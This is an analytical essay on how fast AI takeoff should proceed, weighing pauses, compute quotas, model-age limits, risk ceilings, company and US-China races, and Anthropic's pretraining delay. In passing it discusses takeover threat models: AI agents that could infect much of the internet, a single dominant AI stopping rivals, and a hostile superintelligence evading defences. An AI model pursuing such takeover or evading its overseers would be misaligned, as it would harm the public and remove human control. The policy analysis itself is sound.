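Gan's figures so far leave out the best argument for pausing late, that researchers may learn more from stronger AI. A second argument is that early lessons may stop applying as AI changes. Gan tests both by assuming that a month of research becomes up to three times as productive by the end of takeoff, and that up to half of what people know at the start becomes useless by then. Each pause in the table lasts 12 months and moves computing power from capability research to safety research.

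| Productivity of research at the end of takeoff | Early knowledge that still applies at the end | Best month to pause | Risk after pausing at the start | Risk after pausing in the best month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Three times as high | All | 0 | 15% | 15% |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2 | 31% | 31% |
| Three times as high | Half | 9 | 30% | 27% |

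Better research tools alone don't justify waiting here. AI covers only about three tenths of the capability index in the first twelve months, so by then a month of research is less than 40 percent more productive. Research productivity doubles only after month 16, when running the AI is very dangerous. Waiting noticeably lowers the risk only if early knowledge also goes out of date, and even then by just three points.

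Research could improve by much more than a factor of three. Amodei's comparison of early chatbots to bacteria, for instance, implies a far larger improvement between the models of 2023 and those of 2026. But that comparison is between the present and a time well before takeoff, so it doesn't show how much more researchers would learn by waiting until takeoff is nearly over.

A government that limits monthly risk may have to pause at a different date and accept more risk in total. Suppose it wants to keep the hazard rate below 0.15 a month, and the assumptions in the last row of the table hold. Only a pause that starts between months 13.5 and 15.8 would stay within the limit. An earlier pause would leave too little surviving knowledge to protect people from the final models, and a later one would start after the hazard had passed the limit. The best permitted pause, at month 13.5, leaves a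 total risk of about 32 percent. Pausing at month 9 would reduce that to 27 percent, but the hazard would exceed the limit near the end.

Gan's main ceiling is stricter, at just under 0.05 a month for three companies together, and no 12-month pause of this kind meets it. Without safety knowledge, the state hazard of the final model would be 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve it almost six times. Even if a company used all its computing power for safety, the halvings would take about three months each at Gan's assumed learning rate, or 17 months in total. Gan assumes that a rival limits the delay to 12 months, so the whole takeoff can last at most 30 months. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no company can meet both the ceiling and the deadline.

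Under more favourable assumptions, Gan finds a policy that keeps both. The company spends the first year only on safety, then follows its original path a year late. Its computing power has quadrupled by then, so it can match its original rate of progress with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for more safety research. The growing stock of chips would cause an overhang if the company used it to catch up, but under this policy it protects people.

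With Gan's assumed learning rate, this policy cuts the risk of catastrophe to 2 percent. If research is only 69 percent as productive, the risk is 8 percent and the company just meets its ceiling. These good results depend on knowledge from early models remaining fully useful to the end, and on the company serving no customers for 30 months.

### Where four pacing rules add time

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to slow AI. One is a temporary pause, during which companies could use their computing power only to serve customers. Another sets minimum shares of computing power, such as 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for published safety research. Instead of setting shares, the government could bar companies from doing AI research with models less than about nine months old. Finally, it could cap each company's monthly risk, as estimated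 by outside assessors.

A pause adds time at whatever level of AI exists when it begins. Minimum shares add most of their time early, while AI is still relatively weak. The age limit adds most of its time later, because its effect depends on how much AI has improved in the last nine months. If the newest models make research 10 percent faster than nine-month-old ones do, the limit slows research only slightly. If they make it three times as fast, the limit cuts that speed by two thirds. The limit therefore slows a fast takeoff more than a slow one, so people who doubt that takeoff will be fast have less reason to oppose it. A risk ceiling slows companies only once AI is dangerous enough to exceed it, which in Gan's scenario happens after month 13.

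Gan compares similar rules under ten assumptions about safety research. Most settings delay takeoff by about a year when research is as productive as Gan expects.

| Rule | When it adds most of its time | Change in the probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pause near the start, with more safety research | Early | Down 21 to 68 points |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | Early | Down 15 to 71 points |
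| Age limit on models used for research | Late | From up 12 to down 36 points |
| Monthly risk ceiling | Late | From up 24 to down 74 points |

Gan's results favour extra time early in the takeoff, because only the early rules reduce risk under all ten assumptions. The AI Futures Project values extra time more near the end, when it thinks going too fast is most dangerous and stronger AI could help with alignment and government, so it criticises minimum shares for adding time mostly early. They differ partly because Gan assumes the danger of each new step doesn't depend on how quickly companies take it. If haste makes late steps more dangerous, slowing down at the end is worth more than Gan's results suggest. The project also expects a good ceiling to make companies withdraw dangerous models and use safer designs, and Gan's version leaves out these effects.

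Acting early also has a practical advantage, because anyone who plans to slow down at the last moment has to recognise that moment. In Gan's scenario, the hazard rate crosses the ceiling at month 13. A regulator who takes three months to notice and respond would act when the rate is already nearly four times the ceiling. Governments that wait may also change their minds about slowing down.

By November, writing on the project's own blog had become much more sceptical about starting with risk assessments. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, compares this plan to driving towards a cliff and braking only near the edge. Nobody yet knows how to show that a dangerously capable model is safe, so Westover expects companies under commercial pressure to get approval for models they shouldn't build. He recommends simpler rules for now, such as a six-month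 age limit on models used for AI research or a tight cap on the computing power spent on it. The August proposal had already called the ceiling the hardest option to carry out well, but Westover goes further, arguing that slowing down is too urgent to wait for better assessments.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, estimate that such a cap would delay the intelligence explosion by roughly a year if companies could use at most 15 percent of their computing power to improve AI from January 2027. They think a year probably isn't enough to prevent a takeover, so they want governments to use that time to agree on something more lasting. Independent auditors would check how companies use their chips, which is easier than estimating the chance of catastrophe.

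### The costs of holding back

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, uses "capability restraint" to mean the ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it. He says safe development also depends on progress in safety research and the ability to evaluate risk. How much restraint is needed depends heavily on these other two. If people can't tell which systems are dangerous, they will have to hold back some harmless ones as well, and if safety research isn't making progress, they may have to hold back for a very long time.

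Some of the loss falls on AI's users. In Gan's scenario, customers lose 13 percent of the value they would otherwise get from AI over five years under the policy that gives them nothing for 30 months. A less strict version devotes all computing power to safety for only 7.5 months, then divides it between research, safety and customers. This reduces the five-year loss to 4.1 percent, although customers still lose about half the value in the first two years. At the assumed learning rate, it leaves a catastrophe risk of 8 percent, compared with 2 percent for the stricter policy.

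Delaying medical advances could do much more harm. If superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived, about 62 million people would die during a year's delay. That is a generous assumption, since new treatments take time to test and distribute. Even so, 62 million is about 0.75 percent of the world's population, so a year's delay would save more existing lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points. This ignores how many years each person has left, but it suggests that the case for delay doesn't depend entirely on counting future generations.

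A pause might also last far longer than anyone intended. Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this is unlikely because people who want AI's benefits won't forget about them, and she considers the harm from too much regulation tiny compared with the harm from too little. Her first point seems reasonable for a pause of a few years, since companies would have a strong incentive to get it lifted. But elderly or seriously ill people could lose their chance of treatment even in a short pause.

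### Anthropic's six-week delay

In September 2026 Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down now. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face. He thought that within six to twelve months a similar group of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet by infecting vast numbers of computers, causing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He asked companies to take enough time to make their models safe and have outsiders check the work, without asking them to stop training.

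In November Amodei reported the first concrete steps in a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He still calls pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", but thinks companies must slow down during the period he considers most dangerous. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main announcement, that Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay is mostly meant to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft, and Amodei says no incident prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company has also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to alignment and other projects.

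Anthropic's delay of one training run will probably postpone dangerous AI by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, gives a median estimate of two to three days, though he thinks his model slightly underestimates the effect. During the delay, Anthropic's staff can keep improving algorithms and running smaller experiments, which builds up a small overhang of ideas they can apply when pretraining begins.

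Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate, since six weeks can be a commercial sacrifice for one company and still hardly change when dangerous AI arrives. Some readers of StanislavKrym's post doubted that Anthropic was sacrificing anything, since it might have been between training runs. Another reader cited the transfer of staff as evidence that it was.

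The transfer may matter more than the delay. At Gan's assumed rate of learning, two or three extra days would remove less than 1 percent of later hazard. A hundred skilled people working on alignment could easily remove more, if they stay on that work after January.

Anthropic is also trying out a waiting period, a milder form of the age limit. For 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on making AI more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that such a rule would add time mostly late in the process if it applied to every improvement in AI from now on.

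| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The delay grows because each model contributes to the next one later than it otherwise would. Gould and Bostock (2026) get similar results for superintelligence in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. A 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. They also used the AI Futures Project's model, so this isn't an independent check. They note that research carries on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse, and that the proposals would add much less than the extra year or two Amodei hoped for in September.

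Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the 14-day wait to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland is more positive, partly because Anthropic will get practice at holding a model back. But he thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that the US's lead over China is too short for it to do this alone.

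## How competition sets the pace

If Anthropic loses customers because of its six-week delay, it bears that loss alone, while everyone shares whatever safety the delay brings. A company that speeds up keeps the commercial gain but spreads the extra risk to everyone. As a result, companies can end up rushing through a short and very dangerous takeoff that none of them wants, and so can rival countries.

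### Three companies in a race

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan models three identical companies in the takeoff described earlier. Each chooses a fixed share of its computing power for capability research. Another 5 percent goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers. If the world survives, the company that becomes the market leader wins half of the industry's value, and all three split the other half equally. A year's head start multiplies a company's odds of beating a rival by 2.5. A catastrophe at any one company destroys all three.

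Suppose all three companies put half their computing power into capability research, and one considers finishing a month later. Its chance of winning the prize would fall from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, lowering its expected value by 2.5 percent, and waiting an extra month for its profits would lower it by another 0.25 percent. The delay would also make catastrophe less likely. Near full speed, a month's delay by all three lowers cumulative hazard, H, by about 0.08. Each company causes only a third of the hazard, so a delay by one lowers H by just under 0.03, which raises its expected value by about 2.75 percent. This gain only offsets the loss, so the company has no reason to slow down.

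If all three delayed together, their chances of winning would stay the same, and each would lose 0.25 percent and gain about 8 percent. They would therefore all benefit from a rule that slowed them equally, and would want it tightened until another month of delay gained them only 0.25 percent.

| Companies | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
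| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four or five, racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three, racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two, racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three, if a head start didn't help win the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three, under a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Research continues even at a share of 0.06 percent, because computing power doubles every six months in this model. By month 69, that share amounts to more than three times the computing power that a racing company uses for research at the start. Each company's expected value is also more than three times as high under the common rule as in the race. The companies race anyway, which produces the highly concentrated danger of Gan's 18-month takeoff.

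The prize and the shared risk reinforce each other. If a head start didn't help win the prize, the risk would be 12 percent. If the companies competed for the prize but each counted the full risk from its own research, it would be 33 percent. With both effects, it is 75 percent, because a company that counts only a third of the risk needs only a third of the reward to accept the same increase in speed. Adding companies makes this worse, which partly offsets the advantage, discussed earlier, that several AIs may be able to restrain one another.

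### How much the result depends on its inputs

The 18 months and the 75 percent are inputs here too, and Gan set the value of a head start so that racing companies would choose a research share of 50 percent. Nobody has measured what a head start is worth. At half the value Gan set, takeoff would last 29 months and the risk would be 49 percent. At twice that value, the companies would use every chip they could for capability research.

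The case for a common rule is weaker if AI is less dangerous. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent, the rule lowers it to just under 4 percent, a reduction of 21 percentage points instead of 69. The best research share under the rule rises to 0.72 percent, which gives a takeoff of about four years by Gan's formula. The prize also accounts for less of the racing, because companies that ignore two thirds of a small risk have little reason to wait even without a prize. Below a full-speed risk of about 12 percent, they would exceed the 50 percent share out of impatience alone.

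The companies in Gan's model, unlike real ones, also can't adjust their speed in response to their rivals. Being able to do so might let companies hold back for as long as the others do. Gan cites a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, though a slower pace is harder to sustain when they can hide their progress. The common rule also maximises the companies' own value, so it leaves out both the people a catastrophe would kill and the customers and patients who would benefit from faster progress.

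### Slowing alone, or publishing everything

One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of the three cuts its research share to 0.06 percent, the other two cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent, because a head start is worth slightly less to them with only one serious competitor left. The total risk falls from 75 to 57 percent, about a quarter of the reduction under the common rule. If one company cuts its share to 10 percent, the risk falls to 68 percent, compared with 52 percent if all three companies make the same cut. Both cuts are much larger sacrifices than Anthropic's delay. In the model, a voluntary pledge by all three wouldn't last, because each would gain by breaking it.

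Publishing research could slow the companies without a rule on speed. If each company published everything it learned about improving AI as soon as it learned it, all three would work from the same frontier and none could get a head start. Extra work by one company would bring everyone's finish forward, but by only a third as much as it would bring forward that company's own finish without sharing. The company's benefit from working harder would therefore shrink in line with its share of the risk. Gan finds that companies in this position slow to the same pace as under the common rule.

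Real publication falls short of this. A company that publishes six months late has a six-month head start, which would multiply its odds against each rival by about 1.6 in this model. Companies would probably keep their most valuable research private, so they would still have a reason to race. Foreign rivals could also read the published work. The AI Futures Project recommends making all AI research public under an international agreement, but thinks it would be less desirable for the United States to do so alone.

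### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Each company agreed to four layers of oversight: controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that reviews the results.

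The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't mention how fast companies may develop AI. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding", while Amodei stressed that it was only a start. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, also called it a start (*Tech giants vow to safeguard 'super intelligence'*, The Hitavada, 2026). In *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) objects that the accord lets companies decide the scope and scale of their own oversight.

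In Gan's model, the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before from speeding up. It could reduce the risk by making companies do more safety research. If all three raised their safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 54 percent. But they would use some of the added safety to go faster, raising their research share from 50 to 75 percent. With a 25 percent safety share and a common rule on speed, the risk would be 4 percent.

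Gan assumes that audits affect only safety research, and it follows almost directly that the accord doesn't slow anyone. In practice, a board that received an alarming audit might delay a model, but the accord doesn't require this. Its text suggests that the government may later turn the four layers into law, which would make the audits compulsory but still let each company choose its own speed. If the companies agreed on a speed among themselves, they might break competition law, which generally forbids competitors from jointly holding back their products. Gan thinks regulators could treat an agreement on the pace of research differently from one on prices or output, but doesn't show that an exemption would be harmless.

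### How long a lead lasts

A US law could bind every American company, but not their Chinese rivals. The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is four to eight months ahead, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Chinese companies would gradually run out of American work to copy.

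Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives a formula for this. Let G be the gap in capability when the leader stops, a the speed of the follower's own research, and δ the fraction of the remaining gap that the follower closes each month by copying. The follower starts at a speed of a + δG. If it was keeping pace with the leader until then, it is G/(a + δG) months behind. As the gap narrows, copying contributes less, and catching up takes

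T = ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

A six-month lag would take twelve months to close if copying supplied about 80 percent of the follower's initial progress. For a four-month lag to take that long, the share would have to be 94 percent, and for an eight-month lag, 58 percent. Nobody has measured the true share, so the estimate that the follower would need a year to catch up is an informed guess.

In Gan's scenario, the leader can pause for at most twelve months before the follower overtakes it. The chance that either country causes a catastrophe is 80 percent if both race, and a twelve-month pause spent on safety research lowers it to 29 percent. This assumes that the danger ends everywhere once either country completes its takeoff. If instead each country's takeoff remains dangerous until that country completes it, the pause lowers the risk only from 99 to 94 percent.

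The leader could also slow down without stopping, but if it cut its research share to the 0.06 percent that the common rule for companies recommends, the follower would overtake it after about 14 months. The leader needs a share of at least 0.85 percent to stay ahead until the end. The global risk would still be 72 percent, because the follower's AI becomes nearly as capable while its safety research runs at half the leader's pace. If companies keep their usual 5 percent for safety, the best constant research share is 2.5 percent, with a risk of 57 percent. A rule that allowed 5 percent for capability research and required 25 percent for safety would lower the risk to 41 percent.

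Some rules that reduce the leader's risk increase the risk to the world. With no foreign rival, Gan's monthly risk ceiling lowers the leader's risk from 75 to 65 percent, and an age limit on models used for research lowers it to 68 percent. When a rival is racing, the ceiling raises the global risk from 80 to 97 percent, and the age limit raises it to 87 percent. Most of the delay from both rules comes late, when the follower can catch up and both countries are running very dangerous AI. Foreign competition therefore strengthens Gan's case for slowing down early.

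If better security halved the rate at which the follower copies the leader's work, the leader could pause for 15 months instead of 12, and the global risk after the longest pause would fall from 29 to 18 percent. But tighter security conflicts with the idea of slowing domestic companies by having them publish their research. To do both, a government would have to find some way to share discoveries among its own companies without sharing them with foreign ones.

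### How long an agreement can last

If both countries paused, neither would lose ground to the other. In Gan's scenario, a two-year mutual pause lowers the global risk to 7 percent, and a three-year pause lowers it to about 2 percent. These figures assume that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the danger continues after that, the two-year pause leaves a risk of 79 percent.

Each country would be tempted to continue in secret, so the agreement would need inspections. Gan assigns invented values to what each country could get: 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it gets ahead unopposed, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the other gets ahead. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its programme and both race. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of being caught in time reaches about 32 percent, because 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.68 × 3.2 is roughly 2.5.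 Protection at that level is weak, since a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

Inspectors must catch a secret programme before it overtakes the other country, and they have less time to do so the longer the pause lasts. The gap in capability stays the same, but both countries keep adding chips, so a programme that starts later advances faster. Inspections must therefore become more intensive and more expensive. Mutual restraint is worth 1.5 more to each country than a race, so neither will pay more than 1.5 for inspections.

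| Months into the pause | Time a secret programme needs to overtake | Cost of enough inspections to deter it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 12.0 months | 0.86 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 1.20 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 1.46 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 1.80 |

The cost of inspections reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, after which both countries would rather race than pay it. Halving that cost would extend the agreement to at least month 31.8, while doubling it would prevent any agreement from starting. If the countries also promised to do equal amounts of safety research, and inspectors checked this, cooperation would be worth more and the agreement could last until month 25.5. If a country needed two months to restart its programme after a warning, the agreement could last only until month 10.9.

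Closely matched countries find it harder to reach an agreement. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could overtake it in 4.4 months, because the follower would rely on its own research instead of copying. The two couldn't reach an agreement at the original price of inspections, but they could at half that price.

These dates depend heavily on the invented values, so they shouldn't be read as forecasts for a real treaty. When Gan uses the takeoff scenario's own risks, a race is so deadly that the leader wouldn't restart even if it caught the follower cheating. The leader's threat to restart becomes believable only after safety research has made a race more survivable, so the agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. With a full-speed risk of 25 percent, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so much less that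 the agreement fails almost immediately. Gan also assumes that a temporary lead is enough to win strategically. In the scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still finishes takeoff first.

The mechanism behind the dates seems more reliable than the dates themselves. Any pause that lets chips accumulate leaves less time to respond to cheating, so limits on new chips should help an agreement last. This matters for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, in which the United States and China pause for five years while inspectors count chips and audit datacentres. The project proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to guard against the overhang the pause would create.

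### Less careful rivals

Amodei, quoted by Lifland, opposes a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". A similar argument applies within a country, where a careful company that slows down may let a careless one finish first. Gan's model of a race between companies can't test this, because all the companies in it are equally careful.

An invented example shows when the objection succeeds. Suppose the first developer to finish determines what happens to everyone. A careful developer has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe if it races and a 10 percent chance if it slows down, while a careless one has a 40 percent chance. If the careless developer has a 20 percent chance of winning a race, the total risk is 24 percent. Slowing down reduces the total as long as the careless developer's chance of finishing first stays below 47 percent. The careful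 developer can therefore reduce the total risk by giving up some of its lead, but not all of it.

The AI Futures Project thinks the American lead is large enough for a temporary slowdown, and that the United States could speed up again if China were about to overtake it. China might also choose to slow down, since it has its own reasons to want AI to be safe. Even if it didn't, slower American progress would give it less to copy. The project adds that American companies can't yet protect their models from a determined government, so racing ahead could give China superhuman AI soon after the United States builds it. A slower pace combined with much better security might increase the American lead when it matters most.

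The option of speeding up again is probably the weakest of these replies. To use it, the government would have to know how large its lead over China was, taking into account any secret Chinese programmes. It would also be resuming the race with little lead left, possibly at a more dangerous level of capability.

Lifland agrees with Amodei that the United States shouldn't simply let China win. But he thinks the American lead is too short to make the risk very small on its own, so he wants an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China insisted on racing anyway, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing, while trying to slow China down. The negotiators would have about a year, by the project's estimate.

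## Whether the danger ends when takeoff ends

Most of the risk figures above count only the risk before takeoff ends. Gan justifies this by suggesting that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, if still under human control, could help align its successors. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), which models whether faster science is worth its dangers, assumes that humanity cannot go extinct once it has transformative AI. Without such an assumption, a fast takeoff doesn't make the danger brief. If AI remains dangerous for ten years after takeoff, people face at least ten years of danger whether takeoff lasted a week or a year. Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery likewise works only if the patient is healthier after the operation.

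### What could end the danger

An aligned superintelligence might protect people from all other threats. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that safe, powerful AI could automate many measures against other catastrophes. It might detect new diseases early or find flaws in software before attackers do. A fast takeoff would provide this protection sooner but leave developers less time to make sure the AI is aligned. The lost time probably matters more, unless existing AI is very dangerous. At the background risk in Binder's example, getting this protection a year earlier reduces risk by only about a tenth of a percentage point.

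The danger could also end if one company, government or AI became strong enough to stop everyone else from building dangerous AI. A fast takeoff makes this more likely, since the leader may complete its takeoff before its rivals begin theirs. But this would remove only the danger posed by rivals' AI. The dominant actor would still have to keep its own AI under control, and nobody could correct it if it failed or abused its power.

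A third possibility is that defences built up gradually will end the danger. *Duration of the time of perils* quotes Carl Shulman, who thinks extinction risk will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries if civilisation survives. Cheap detectors, barriers and sterilisation would stop engineered diseases, and small local supply chains would regrow after a disaster. A slow takeoff gives people more time to install these defences. In a fast one, they would face superhuman AI with roughly the defences they had at the start. Even a few decades is much longer than most forecasts of takeoff. These defences would also probably work better against a pandemic than against a hostile superintelligence looking for ways round them.

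The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, doubts that better institutions would reduce the risk enough. He argues that uniting the large countries would make each responsible for at most twenty times as many people, so reducing the risk would be at most twenty times as important to them. Even if the hazard fell by the same factor, from 1 percent a month to 0.05 percent, the chance of catastrophe over a century would still be 45 percent.

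### What could keep it going

One company's fast takeoff doesn't by itself stop others from following. If three companies, each six months behind the last, all took one month to get from near-human to far-superhuman AI, people would face three short periods of danger spread over 13 months, unless the first company's AI stopped the other two companies. Cheaper computing power would then let more developers do the same. After a slow takeoff, more people will probably have powerful AI from the beginning, which could prolong the danger or help to contain it.

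Companies would also have commercial reasons to keep improving AI. Top-Expert-Dominating AI is a milestone chosen by forecasters, and more capable systems could follow it, each with its own step hazard. If takeoff was fast because AI research turned out to be easy, progress would probably stay fast afterwards. Government regulations that slowed takeoff might also remain in force. The step hazard would end only when AI reached some limit on useful capability or people agreed to stop improving it.

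Some kinds of safety also need constant maintenance. Companies have to run monitors, protect their models from theft and keep staff who know how to shut systems down. Old safety methods may stop working as AI changes. If people add 0.08 units of safety knowledge a month, but 2 percent of the existing stock becomes obsolete each month, the stock levels off at 4 units, where gains and losses balance. A state hazard of 0.06 a month would then never fall below 0.0011, and at that level the chance of catastrophe over fifty years is 48 percent. The stock levels off at the same point after a fast or a slow takeoff, so speed makes little difference in the long run. A slow takeoff might teach people better maintenance habits, but it also gives them more time to become dependent on AI, and gradual disempowerment could continue after takeoff even if nothing went wrong during it.

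### The worked example with lasting danger

In the constant-speed example, the danger stopped at month T. Suppose instead that state hazard continues after takeoff while knowledge keeps growing. At any date t, the state hazard is h · e^(−σt), whether or not takeoff is over. Adding this up over all future time gives h/σ, so speed affects only the step hazard:

H = h/σ + k(1 − e^(−σT)) / (σT).

With h = 0.06, σ = 0.08 and k = 1, the first term is 0.75 for every length of takeoff.

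| Takeoff period | H during takeoff | H after takeoff | Total H | Probability of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instant | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.75 | 83% |
| 14 months | 1.11 | 0.24 | 1.35 | 74% |
| 45 months | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.02 | 64% |

The second column gives the earlier result, in which stretching an instant takeoff to 14 months increased the risk. When the danger after takeoff also counts, the same change lowers H from 1.75 to 1.35, and every further month lowers it more. The result reverses because the state hazard now continues after takeoff ends. Rushing therefore no longer reduces the time people spend with dangerous AI, and slowing down only delays the risky steps until people know more about safety.

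With these numbers, slowing down helps at every length of takeoff if more than a third of the state hazard remains afterwards. Anyone who argues for rushing on these grounds therefore has to show that completing takeoff removes at least two thirds of the hazard. If more capable AI is also more dangerous to have around, the argument for slowing down is stronger, because a slower takeoff also postpones the most dangerous systems.

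If the danger outlasts takeoff, a fast takeoff also involves a much longer period of risk. Even after an instant takeoff, 43 percent of the cumulative hazard remains, and 90 percent of that remainder takes about 29 months to pass.

The assumption matters even more in Gan's accelerating scenario, where the AI at the end of a full-speed takeoff has a state hazard of about 0.6 a month. If this hazard continued after month 18 and fell only as people learned, it would add 0.6/0.086, or about 7, to H, making catastrophe practically certain. Under the policy of spending a year on safety research and then following the original path a year late, the risk would rise only from 2 to about 5 percent, because people would know much more by the time they had the final system.

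Gan's own version with lasting danger scales all the hazards down to keep the full-speed risk at 75 percent. By Gan's formulas, about five sixths of the hazard comes after takeoff. The worst three months contain only about a fifth of the total hazard, compared with three quarters when the danger ends with takeoff. In this version, an 18-month takeoff would therefore produce spread-out risk, with the same total risk as before.

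| Rule | Fall in risk if danger ends with takeoff | Fall in risk if state hazard continues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 59 points | 64 points |
| Early pause with more safety research | 55 points | 56 points |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 11 points | 52 points |
| Age limit on models used for research | 7 points | 30 points |

Rules that add time late gain the most when danger outlasts takeoff, because what people learn just before takeoff ends protects them for the whole period afterwards. The disagreement over whether to slow down early or late therefore depends partly on what happens after takeoff. In Gan's scenario, though, lasting danger only narrows the gap, and the early rules still do better.

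### If learning slows or stops

The worked example assumes that people keep learning about safety at the same rate forever. If they stopped when takeoff ended, the hazard would never fall further. Catastrophe would then be certain eventually, as it is in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model when technology stops advancing for good. Takeoff speed would affect only the expected time until catastrophe.

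| Takeoff period | Hazard rate after takeoff | Average time until catastrophe | Chance of catastrophe within ten years of takeoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instant | 6% a month | 17 months | Over 99% |
| 14 months | 2% a month | 4 years | 90% |
| 45 months | 0.16% a month | 51 years | 18% |

A slow takeoff looks very good in this comparison because people do all their learning before takeoff ends. In practice, they would probably have a strong reason to keep learning after a fast takeoff, especially if AI could do the research.

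Learning that slows down can also make long-run survival impossible, even if it never stops. Suppose the hazard in month n is 6/n percent, so it is 6 percent in the first month, 3 percent in the second and 2 percent in the third. H then grows without limit, but so slowly that it reaches only 0.42 after fifty years, which is a 34 percent chance of catastrophe. A participant in the discussion under *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* suspected, without having checked, that Aschenbrenner's earlier growth model depends on a similar point. In that model, humanity has a good chance of lasting only if safety research cuts risk exponentially and fast enough. A constant σ assumes that risk falls exponentially, and nobody knows whether real safety research would sustain that decline for decades.

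### A passage or a condition

Thorstad's paper is mainly about how valuable it is to reduce extinction risk, but its argument depends on how long the danger lasts. Many people who think the risk is high now also expect it to become very low if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis and finds it poorly supported. Someone with a 20 percent chance of dying each day has a 64 percent chance of surviving a weekend, but almost no chance of surviving a year. Similarly, if pessimists are right about the present level of danger and it lasts for many centuries, humanity has a poor chance of surviving.

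Thorstad's basic reason for doubt is that future technology will probably be much more powerful than ours. If powerful technology makes the present dangerous, the future could be worse. Safety technology can also create new risks. A system for deflecting asteroids from the Earth, for instance, could also direct them towards it. Thorstad criticises Aschenbrenner's earlier model for treating consumption as the source of danger, when most of the feared risk comes from technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's newer model makes the hazard depend directly on technology, which answers that criticism but not the concern that safety technology can itself be dangerous.

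However, Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself ends the danger, for example by putting civilisation under a single entity able to manage the risks. So the paper is only weak evidence against the two routes that depend most on AI, an aligned protector and a dominant actor.

Some of Thorstad's critics see AI risk as a dangerous period that humanity has to get through. In a discussion under *Summary*, a forum post about another of Thorstad's papers, one critic argued that either some way of organising society makes the risk very low or none does. If one exists, people will search for it, and the danger that matters is what they face before reaching it. Another participant compared AI to nuclear weapons, which have been a permanent danger since their invention, rising and falling with international politics. On this view, people might live with a risk of around 1 percent and never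 get it much lower. The critic accepted that this could happen, but replied that humanity would then be unlikely to have a very long future. The critic thought the important question was whether there was any real chance of doing better, and also agreed that a gradual decline in risk would have the same effect as a dangerous period with a clear end.

Part of this dispute is about what level of risk counts as safe. At 1 percent a century, civilisation would last about 10,000 years on average, which is a short time to a philosopher thinking about millions of years. But that hazard is 1,200 times lower than 1 percent a month, so for anyone who had lived through takeoff, the danger would be practically over. A risk of 1 percent a year would add 1.0 to H over the following century, about eight times as much as a year-long takeoff at 1 percent a month, even though each month after takeoff would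 be less dangerous than the months during it.
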